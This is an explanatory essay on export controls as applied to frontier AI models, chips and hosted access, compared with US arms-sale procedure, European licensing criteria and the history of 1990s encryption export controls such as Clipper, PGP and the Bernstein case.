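# How Governments Decide Whether to Export or Release Frontier AI

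## What governments decide when AI crosses a border or is published

Export control laws let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory and who abroad may have them. States created these laws mainly to control weapons and the machines and materials used to make them. Since 2022, the United States has also applied them to the chips that companies use to train advanced artificial intelligence. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department extended them to two frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and to the use of those two models over the internet. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this step as unprecedented. The US government also asks developers to let it examine frontier models before release.

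Officials take much of their practice for these decisions from the arms trade, and it fits AI unevenly. When the United States sells a fighter aircraft abroad through its Foreign Military Sales programme, the Department of Defense acts as the seller and a letter of offer and acceptance sets the terms. A known buyer receives a known number of aircraft and will need spare parts and software updates for as long as they fly. A developer who posts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, on a public website has no such buyer. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and each download is another complete copy that the developer cannot recall.

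When a person in Paris uses an American model over the internet, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends questions and receives answers, and the provider can end the service at any moment. At the G7 summit of June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* contrasts this arrangement with the leading Chinese models, which anyone can download and run anywhere.

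An official deciding on the aircraft sale can count the machines, identify the user, send inspectors later and withhold parts if the buyer breaks the terms. Which of these powers depend on the good being scarce and hard to copy, and which would still work for a file or a service? Governments have faced versions of this question over encryption, spyware and gun designs, and their answers have varied.

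### The vocabulary of export law

US law first sorts exports by type. Weapons and defence services are on the US Munitions List, and the State Department controls their export. Most other things with military value are dual-use items, which are goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. The same navigation electronics can be used in an airliner or a bomber.

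The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on dual-use exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). A company that wants to ship an industrial laser to Brazil consults the EAR, but it would apply to the State Department to sell a missile.

Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR cover nearly every item in the United States and every US-origin item wherever it is. They also cover foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (25 percent by value for most destinations) and some foreign products made with specified US technology or software. An item within this scope needs a licence only in some cases, depending on whether BIS has put it on its control list, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

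Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to India. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. The definition covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which a computer executes. That distinction predates frontier models, and a weights file, which nobody can read as instructions, does not fit clearly into either category.

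Most licence requirements depend on what is being exported, but an end-use control depends on how the item will be used or who will use it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises a current example, a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the centre supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The same shipment may not need a licence if the data centre has different customers.

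BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for specified items by sending it an unpublished "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

### Chips, weights, hosted access and published work

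Chips are the most like the aircraft. They travel as freight, each is in one place at a time, and BIS can require a licence before they leave the US or before a foreign factory that depends on US technology ships them. Getting them back is harder, so BIS is using its November 2026 rule to try to control how they are used after export. It now treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs its authorisation. Chips already installed in a foreign data centre can therefore need a new licence if the centre starts serving different customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

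The duty falls on whoever holds the hardware, including an operator who had no part in importing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that ECRA supports every part of the rule, because BIS itself had backed a bill to extend the statute to remote access, which Congress has not passed. An operator abroad who ignores the condition still has the chips, so the rule works only to the extent that the operator fears penalties or wants more chips.

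Model weights move as a file. While the file stays secret, the developer can stop its spread by guarding it, and sending it out of the country is plainly an export. A January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models on the control list, and BIS removed that entry in November 2026. Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, as almost everything in the country is, but the list no longer has an entry specifically for them.

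Under the EAR's provision on encrypted files, the controlled act is giving someone a usable copy. According to *Part 734*, a company that sends or stores unclassified software abroad with end-to-end encryption has not exported it, provided that the encryption meets federal standards and the company does not deliberately store the file in a country under a US arms embargo. If the sender knows that handing over the key will open the file to someone not entitled to it, handing over the key needs the same authorisation as handing over the software. A later licence decision cannot undo the transfer once a foreign recipient has a usable copy.

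Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The provider can stop that access, and a government can order it to do so. It is unsettled whether US export law supports such an order. BIS had long advised that a company supplying computing capacity falls outside the EAR because it ships nothing to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies similar reasoning to models, arguing that a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code and that a person who types prompts sees neither weights nor code.

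The Commerce Department could best reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a massive number of questions and trains another model on the answers. On that view, access is a slow form of release. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The argument is stronger as policy than as a reading of the regulation. Distillation also limits how far a company can undo hosted access. After the June 2026 order, the AI company Anthropic switched off its model Fable 5 for every user and restored it on 1 July, which an aircraft seller could not do with a delivered fleet. But users kept whatever they had learned from the model or trained on its answers.

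The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) largely exclude published research and code. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software once the owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example by posting it on an open website. The EAR also exclude fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but this exclusion ends if they or their employer decide to keep the results proprietary.

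Open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, can fall under the same exclusion. The January 2025 rule expressly left them out, although Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) cautioned that the outcome for a given model would depend on the terms of its licence. This is odd from a security point of view, because a company may need permission to send a controlled file to one foreign customer but may not need it to give the same file to the whole world. The two exceptions to the exclusion are some encryption software and files ready to load into a machine that makes a gun. Like model weights, both do something as soon as a machine runs them.

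A government that wants to stop publication has to act beforehand, for example by classifying the work or attaching conditions to research funding. It can punish the publisher after the work is out, but that doesn't remove the copies people already have.

### Permission, promotion, review and withdrawal

Governments do four things to these objects, and people arguing publicly about "controlling AI" often confuse them. Licensing requires the exporter to apply for an agency's permission before a transfer. The agency can approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, so a licence requirement is not in itself a refusal.

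In export promotion, by contrast, the government wants the sale and helps it along, most directly when it is itself the seller, as with the fighter aircraft. The same office often pursues both aims. In its announcement of the November 2026 chip rule, BIS (2026) committed itself both to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from those who would exploit it. An official with both duties has to decide for each sale whether to treat the foreign customer as a market or a risk.

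Reviewing a model before release informs a government about it but does not by itself give the government power to block the release. On 2 June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary review scheme. It applies to covered frontier models, which the National Security Agency designates for their advanced cyber capabilities. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which are organisations allowed to use a restricted model early. The order expressly rules out reading its section on the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer can decline to take part. Even if every developer takes part, officials who find something alarming must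 persuade the developer to act or use a different legal power.

An order to withdraw a model ends access that people already have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved the same effect with a licence requirement, imposed by letter. This worked because the model was hosted. The provider of a hosted model delivers it again with every answer, so a new requirement ends current use as soon as it takes effect. A new requirement on an aircraft already delivered would affect only later shipments of parts. The same letter would have achieved very little for open weights, because users would already have had their copies.

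### The US bodies and what each protects

*Part 734* sets out how the departments divide ordinary export jurisdiction, and Executive Order 14409 adds the roles that concern frontier models. Both rely on statutes that Congress passed.

| Body | What it decides | What it is there to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, through BIS | Licences for dual-use items | National security and foreign policy, but also economic objectives and US technology leadership |
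| State Department | Exports of weapons and defence services | Foreign policy, external security and world peace |
| Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) | Government-to-government arms sales, together with State | Military strength and the security of military systems |
| Energy Department | Exports of technology for producing special nuclear material | Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons |
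| Treasury Department | Sanctions and embargoes; under the 2026 order, also a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find | Foreign policy and national security by economic means |
| National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department | Which models count as covered frontier models | Classified networks and the country's advantage in cyber operations |
| White House staff, including the National Security Council staff and the National Cyber Director | Little alone; they advise on designations and coordinate the departments | The president's security and technology policy |
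| Congress | Statutes, budgets and oversight | The limits of the powers it has delegated |

The agency formally responsible for a decision is not always the one that made it. BIS issued the November 2026 chip rule but described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the earlier June order had not gone through interagency review, in which several departments comment on a decision and settle their disagreements, and that it did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

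Congress has so far mostly asked questions. Six days after the order, House members wrote to the Commerce Secretary that it appeared to be a significant new application of export control authority to advanced AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

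## How arms-export decisions are made

Congress has a stronger role in weapons exports than in dual-use licensing because the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the president to notify it of large sales before concluding them. Besides Foreign Military Sales, the Act covers direct commercial sales, in which the manufacturer contracts directly with the buyer and needs a licence from the State Department.

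### From request to delivery

A government-to-government sale starts with a letter of request from the buyer, usually sent through the US embassy. The State Department decides whether the country should have the weapon, and the Defense Department works out the version, price and delivery schedule. If an air force asks for fighters, the US may offer a less capable version of the aircraft, with an older radar or without the tools to reprogramme its jamming equipment.

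The Defense Department runs a technology-release review before it makes the offer. The review's committees assess what the buyer, or a spy in the buyer's forces, could learn from the equipment. Separate bodies deal with classified information, stealth and other sensitive technologies, so one sale may have to wait for decisions from several. Congress told the department to set up a framework for improving this process in the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*.

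State then shows the case informally to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) puts this "tiered review" at 20 to 40 days, depending on the weapon and the destination. A senior committee member can place a hold during that time. The Act does not mention holds, but by custom State generally waits until the member is satisfied. In early 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration had given him one hour's warning before formally notifying Congress of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel. Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026) reported that he had sometimes used holds during the Gaza war to get information or assurances.

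Formal notice starts a waiting period set by statute. The thresholds for government-to-government sales are as follows.

| Buyer | Waiting period | Major defence equipment | Other defence articles and services | Design and construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | 15 days | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| All others | 30 days | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million |

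Commercial sales have the same notification thresholds for equipment and services, plus a $1 million threshold for certain firearms. A lot of trade still goes ahead without notice to Congress. In March 2026 an official told AP that the United States had approved $6 billion of sales to three Arab states without notifying Congress, because the sales adjusted earlier packages or were purely commercial. The second reason is puzzling because the Act also requires notice of large commercial sales.

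Congress can stop a notified sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto, but it has never blocked a sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted by wide margins against a package of missiles for Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of two thirds, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead. Five years earlier, the House had voted against selling AWACS radar aircraft to the Saudis, and the Senate let the sale through only after Reagan made written commitments about it. So Congress can change what a buyer gets even when it fails to block the sale. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives them at least 255 seats in the House and 55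 in the Senate, well below the 290 and 67 votes needed for an override if every member votes.

The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did this in 2019 for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Congress passed three resolutions against them, and President Trump vetoed all three. Pompeo's successors have used the power too. Antony Blinken used it for Ukraine and Israel, and in March 2026 alone, Marco Rubio used it for Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait.

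Once the waiting period ends, the two governments can sign. Delivery may be years away, and until then Congress can still block the sale by ordinary legislation, though this would break the contract and offend an ally. For ten years after the original notice, if the weapon becomes more capable or more sensitive than the notice described, the president must justify the change to the committees at least 45 days before delivery. A large enough upgrade counts as a new sale.

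US officials keep checking on exported weapons after delivery. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons the government sold, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers commercial sales. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, inspectors visit the buyer's storage sites and compare serial numbers with delivery records.

### What the orders of 2025 and 2026 changed

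President Trump's two orders on arms transfers could not change the thresholds because they are set in statute. In April 2025 the White House's *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* told State and Defense to propose new ones to Congress. At a House hearing in March 2026, a State Department official still called the thresholds outdated (IANS's *US last year cleared $330 billion in arms sales*). The 2025 order had more effect on procedure, calling for annual lists of priority partners and priority weapons and a plan to consolidate the technology-release approvals. It also told designers to build protection for sensitive technology into new weapons early, so that the United States could export them later without a redesign.

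The second order, Trump's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), directed officials to use foreign purchases to expand American arms production. It asked the Secretary of War for a catalogue of weapons that the United States would encourage allies to buy, and it moved the formal notification of government-to-government sales from the Defense Department to the State Department. It also ordered a plan to reduce what it called the "onerous" process by which buyers get permission to pass weapons on to other countries.

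The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the order puts commercial considerations above strategic ones. This fairly describes the order's emphasis, but a country's role or location in US military plans is still one reason to give it priority.

In November 2026 the State Department announced further changes to its licensing of commercial sales. It aims to decide applications in 50 days instead of 60, presume approval for some error-free applications, and pre-approve certain transfers to trusted governments. IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* noted that much of this was still a proposal. State also wants to shorten the Munitions List. Under one proposal, items removed from the list would move to the Commerce Department, which follows a different procedure.

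### The ladder for a dual-use licence

President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), sets the procedure for reviewing companies' export license applications to the Commerce Department. The State, Defense and Energy departments may each review any application. If the departments disagree, the case can go through three committees, each chaired by Commerce, and then to the president. The time limits for these steps add up to 90 days, the order's overall deadline.

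| Step | Days allowed | Running total | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 | Commerce |
| Departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 | Each department for itself |
| Operating Committee | 14 | 53 | The chair, whom Commerce appoints |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 | Majority of assistant secretaries |
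| Export Administration Review Board | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 | Majority of department heads |
| President | 5 to appeal | 90 | The president |

Suppose Defense objects to the export of an industrial laser to a factory in Brazil. It has 30 days to recommend denial, giving its reasons and citing the statute and regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline, the order treats it as having no objection. If it objects in time, the chair of the Operating Committee hears all the departments but decides alone, and may approve the laser. Defense then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee, and a Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal. If the other departments outvote Defense there, the Secretary of Defense can appeal further by writing to the Commerce Secretary and, after another defeat, to the president. Each appeal takes a more senior person's time, so a department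 will fight only for cases it cares about. If nobody appeals in time, the last decision stands.

Only departments can escalate. The company may present its case at an open session of the Operating Committee, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)*, but the order gives it no right to appeal or go to court.

The order deals with deadlock mainly by sending the case to a higher level. One person decides at the lowest level, so ties can occur only higher up. The 1995 text gave five bodies a vote, but one of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999. The order has no rule for breaking a tie among the remaining four. As a backstop, it requires officials to resolve every application within 90 days or refer it to the president. A case can last much longer, though, because the count pauses while officials wait for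 more information from the applicant, check the foreign recipient or seek assurances from its government.

The departments use the ladder for purposes that its designers probably did not intend. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, interviewed reviewing officials for *Export Controls* (2025). Some said they had recommended denial only to trigger the dispute procedure, because Commerce shares more information once there is a dispute. Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee from seven licences, which they discovered by chance while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven, and that those conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction.

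Workload adds to the chair's influence, since busy reviewers have less time to contest a decision. BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, while the staff of its licensing arm grew from 217 positions to 218 between 2013 and 2024. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 applications, taking 62 days on average (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*). Applications to export AI chips follow the same escalation process. But the order covers only applications, and a decision to impose a new licence requirement does not have to go through these committees.

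### Criteria in Europe

In 2008, the European Union's member states bound themselves to eight published criteria for arms exports, set out in Common Position 2008/944. The first four can oblige a government to refuse an export. They concern its international obligations (such as embargoes), human rights and humanitarian law in the buyer's country, conflict inside that country, and peace in the region. The other four are factors for the government to weigh. They cover the security of member states and their allies, the buyer's record on terrorism and international law, the risk that the weapons will end up with someone else, and whether the buyer can afford them.

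A government may consider its own economic interests, but these are not supposed to affect how it applies the criteria. Each member state decides for itself whether to grant a licence. If one refuses, it tells the others, and a state that wants to approve essentially the same deal within three years of the refusal must first consult the state that refused. After that consultation, the second state can still approve the deal.

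Britain kept eight similar criteria after it left the EU. The Business and Trade Secretary decides on licences, with advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. In September 2024 the government suspended about 30 of some 350 licences for Israel, because it saw a clear risk that Israel might use the items in serious violations of humanitarian law. It exempted parts for the F-35 fighter that went into a shared international pool, even though the criteria pointed towards refusal. Ministers argued that they could not cut off Israel's share without disrupting the whole fleet, and the High Court rejected a challenge to the exemption in June 2025.

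For decades, Germany's most sensitive cases went to the Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee under the chancellor that met in secret. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that the government must tell parliament, if asked, whether the council had approved a particular export, but need not disclose the council's deliberations. In August 2025 the cabinet agreed to transfer the council's work to a new National Security Council.

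### Why governments approve sales

One explanation is that governments follow their strategic interests, arming their friends and denying weapons to their enemies. The economists Anders Akerman and Anna Larsson Seim tested a version of this in *The Global Arms Trade Network 1950–2007* (2014). They used the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's records of all transfers of major weapons and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their characteristics and the distance between them. During the Cold War, two countries were less likely to trade arms the more their political systems differed. That relationship disappeared in the later years of the data. This result is consistent with the strategic explanation, because the Cold War blocs had dissolved, but it leaves more room for other motives.

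Economic interest is an obvious possible motive for arms exports. Export orders keep production lines open and lower the price that the seller's own forces pay for weapons. They can also protect the seller's supply of goods it needs, such as oil. Vincenzo Bove, Claudio Deiana and Roberto Nisticò, in *Global Arms Trade and Oil Dependence* (2018), applied a gravity model to arms and oil and found that countries sell more weapons to the states that supply them with oil. The motive could equally be strategic, because arming an oil supplier protects both the seller's economy and its security. Trade figures cannot separate the two motives.

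Human rights are a cleaner test because they often give governments a reason to refuse a sale. Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer examined arms exports by the United States, Britain, France and Germany after the Cold War in *The Organized Hypocrisy of Ethical Foreign Policy* (2010). They found little evidence that these governments consistently steered weapons away from states that abused human rights, although they had publicly committed to doing so.

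All three studies rely on data about arms deliveries, so a request that a government refused in private looks the same as one that nobody made.

Refusals, conditions and delays are easier to explain by bargaining between agencies, in which the decision depends on which departments take part, what each is meant to protect and what happens if nobody objects. The evidence consists mostly of case histories and audits, such as GAO's finding about the vanished licence conditions. It is good evidence that agencies shape the terms of a sale, but weaker evidence that they decide the outcome, since a president who feels strongly can settle the argument. As a rough illustration, BIS's annual report counts more than 2,100 licences under President Biden for companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that face special export restrictions, and only 16 new ones in the last nine months of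 2025. BIS was advertising its own strictness and comparing a whole presidency with nine months, but the steps for escalating disputes between agencies were the same under both presidents.

### The F-35 offer to the United Arab Emirates

In November 2020 the Trump administration notified Congress of an arms package for the UAE worth about $23 billion, including up to 50 F-35 stealth fighters, armed drones and munitions. In December the Senate rejected attempts to block it, and the UAE signed on 20 January 2021, the administration's last day in office. The UAE suspended talks on the deal in December 2021 and never received the aircraft under it.

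Strategic interest explains the timing of the offer. The UAE had wanted the F-35 for years, but the US had held back, partly because US law commits it to preserving Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. In September 2020 the UAE established relations with Israel, and the Israeli government dropped its objection to the sale the following month. Israel has similarly used spyware export licences to win diplomatic favours.

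The economic motive was strong throughout, because the UAE was rich and a large order would have lowered costs for every other F-35 customer. The sale still did not go through, which suggests that money was not decisive. President Biden's officials reviewed the package and said in April 2021 that they would proceed, but they also wanted assurances about how the UAE would use the aircraft and about its ties with China, including Huawei equipment in its telephone network.

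The bargaining account explains this case better. The White House had pushed the offer through quickly in late 2020, leaving the hardest questions about protecting the technology to later officials with different concerns. When the UAE suspended the talks, it cited technical requirements, limits on its sovereign use of the aircraft, and cost. That same month, it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

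### Where the seller's leverage comes from

The limits the UAE objected to come with almost any advanced American weapon, and they work because weapons are physical goods that can be counted. An inspector who finds 49 missiles where the records show 50 knows that something is wrong, even if she cannot say where the missing one went. Many dual-use goods can be counted in the same way, although BIS checks only a small share of them. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment.

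Weapons also wear out. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to Iran before the 1979 revolution and cut off spare parts after it. Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for decades by stripping others, smuggling parts and making its own, but the embargo made the fleet smaller and less reliable every year.

Training and upgrades make the buyer even more dependent on the seller. Pilots and mechanics need instruction from people who know the aircraft, and a modern fighter depends on software and data files that help it recognise enemy radars. Those files go out of date as the enemy changes its equipment. If the buyer loses access to updates, its aircraft can still fly but become steadily easier to shoot down.

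Supplying arms does not guarantee influence over the recipient. In *Arms as Influence* (1994), John Sislin examined 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms transfers to change a recipient's behaviour, and judged a little over 40 percent of them successful. In a later case, the United States warned Turkey that it would lose its place in the F-35 programme if it accepted a Russian air-defence system. Turkey accepted the system in July 2019, and the United States removed it from the programme within days, although Turkey had already paid for some aircraft and its factories made parts for the F-35.

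A buyer can also turn to another supplier, as the UAE did, or copy the weapon, though copying is slow. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compare imperial Germany's quick imitation of British battleships before the First World War with China's long effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. They argue that stolen designs are no longer enough, because weapons have become so complex that much of the necessary knowledge lies in engineers' experience and in how whole organisations work. Despite years of espionage and heavy spending, China still had trouble building a good enough engine for its own stealth fighter.

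## Encryption exports from the 1970s to 2000

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike a jet engine, it can be copied in seconds, and the copy works as well as the original. But until the end of 1996, the United States licensed most exports of it under the Arms Export Control Act, which also governs sales of fighter jets and missiles.

### Who wanted what

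For most of history, governments and armies were the main users of serious codes, and much of the National Security Agency's (NSA) work is reading other countries' messages. In the 1990s a State Department official told a court that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the US government. The Munitions List therefore covered software that could keep information secret, even when the buyer had a civilian use for it, such as protecting patient records.

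The State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions, with advice from the NSA. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, munitions exporters lacked three protections that applied to items on the Commerce Department's list. For those items, officials had to meet a deadline and consider whether foreign firms already sold an equivalent, and an exporter could ask a judge to review a refusal.

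The NSA mainly wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, and its senior officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run. Licensing also let the agency examine each new product in detail and try to influence its design. In the late 1970s the agency had also tried to restrain research. An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The talk was about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. From 1980 cryptographers could voluntarily submit papers to the NSA before publication, and by 1996 the agency had asked for changes only a few times.

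American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so software firms wanted to sell one version of each product everywhere. Many avoided the cost of a second version by giving all customers the weak encryption allowed for export. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but the version on its website had to be weak because foreigners could download it, and most Americans used that version. The controls therefore also helped the FBI, which wanted to keep its wiretaps useful but had no power to restrict encryption at home. The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption products in the United States.

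Companies and officials disagreed about how strict the system was. The NSA said the government approved nearly all applications, usually within weeks. Companies replied that they never applied to export products that officials had told them would be rejected, and that the real delay came in negotiations before filing. Some companies would talk to the committee only in confidence, because they feared harming their next application.

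The Commerce Department had more sympathy for exporters, and its standards institute had a mandate to support American business. The State Department had its own foreign policy concerns, and once held up an American bank's export of encryption to the bank's branch in China because of China's human rights record. A Swiss firm got the contract. Companies tended to blame the NSA for such refusals even when it had been willing to approve the export.

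### Key lengths and the public code-breaking

An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits. The simplest attack is to try every possible key, and on average the attacker finds the right one about halfway through. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, so searching all the 56-bit keys takes 65,536 times as long.

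In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to move mass-market software to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used 40-bit keys and either of two approved algorithms. The committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could get much stronger products, because the NSA and its allies in government also wanted the world's financial system to be secure.

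The 56-bit length came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key. After the NSA recommended changes, the final version had a 56-bit key, and critics suspected the agency of deliberately weakening it. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. Some of the NSA's other suggestions strengthened DES against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

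Public demonstrations soon showed how little protection these lengths gave.

| Date | Who broke the key | Key length | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | Damien Doligez, at the French institute INRIA | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 40 bits | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
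| July 1998 | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group | 56 bits | A purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours |

The student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. The 1998 machine tested about 90 billion a second. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have been far beyond its capacity. Two months after a private group used the machine to publicly break 56-bit encryption, the White House announced that it would let companies export 56-bit products more freely.

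### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES. Such phones could have made many FBI wiretaps useless if they had become common. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a secret NSA algorithm. Two government bodies would each hold half of each chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. Officials called this key escrow.

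Almost all the written comments on the proposal opposed it, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to defeat the escrow while keeping the encryption. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to identify the key, but the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try false blocks until one passed. Few private customers bought Clipper phones, and foreign companies had good reason to avoid a phone that let the US government listen.

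Officials then offered easier exports in return for escrow. In 1995 they proposed moving software with keys of up to 64 bits to Commerce's list if a government-approved party held a copy of the keys. The National Research Council committee advised against pushing escrow aggressively. It also recommended making 56-bit DES products easy to export and raising the limit as technology improved, as Tech Monitor reported at the time.

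### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and it soon spread abroad. By 1993 federal prosecutors were investigating Zimmermann for possible export violations, although he had told people not to use or download PGP outside the United States. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

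It was hard to say what he might have done wrong, because the law did not make clear who had exported a program if an American uploaded it to an American computer and a foreigner later downloaded it. The committee found no formal document that answered this question. The closest thing was a 1994 letter to one lawyer, in which the State Department apparently accepted the posting of encryption software if the host computer admitted only users from the United States and Canada. The department also seemed to accept posting a file whose name changed every few minutes, if a public notice gave the current name and said that the software was for American and Canadian use only.

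Printed code was easier to export than code on a disk. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained working source code, and copies sold in the United States came with the same code on a disk. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export both. It allowed the book but refused the disk. Many cryptographers ridiculed the decision, asking whether officials thought that terrorists couldn't type. The National Research Council report explains the officials' reasoning more fairly. Typing in the code takes work and introduces errors, and the government was relying on several small obstacles together. It also worried about how many copies would spread, since two copies of a good encryption program abroad would do little harm but 20 million might.

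Scanners made it much easier to turn printed code back into software. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Two years later Zimmermann's company exported the code of a new version in printed volumes. Volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages, corrected the errors and released an international version of the program. The government had reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but it did not use that power against the PGP books.

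### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had written a paper about it, source code that filled less than four printed pages, and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued in 1995, the department said the paper did not need one.

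A federal judge ruled for Bernstein, and the government appealed. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security and foreign policy, and the applicant could not go to court. The government pointed to its 90-day limit for deciding applications, but the judges found the limit worthless because officials could meet it by referring a case to the president, who had no deadline.

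The majority's narrow holding did not decide whether object code, the form that a computer executes, was speech. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, argued that even source code was mainly a tool, because most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt something and few can read it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own academic work, without striking them down for everyone.

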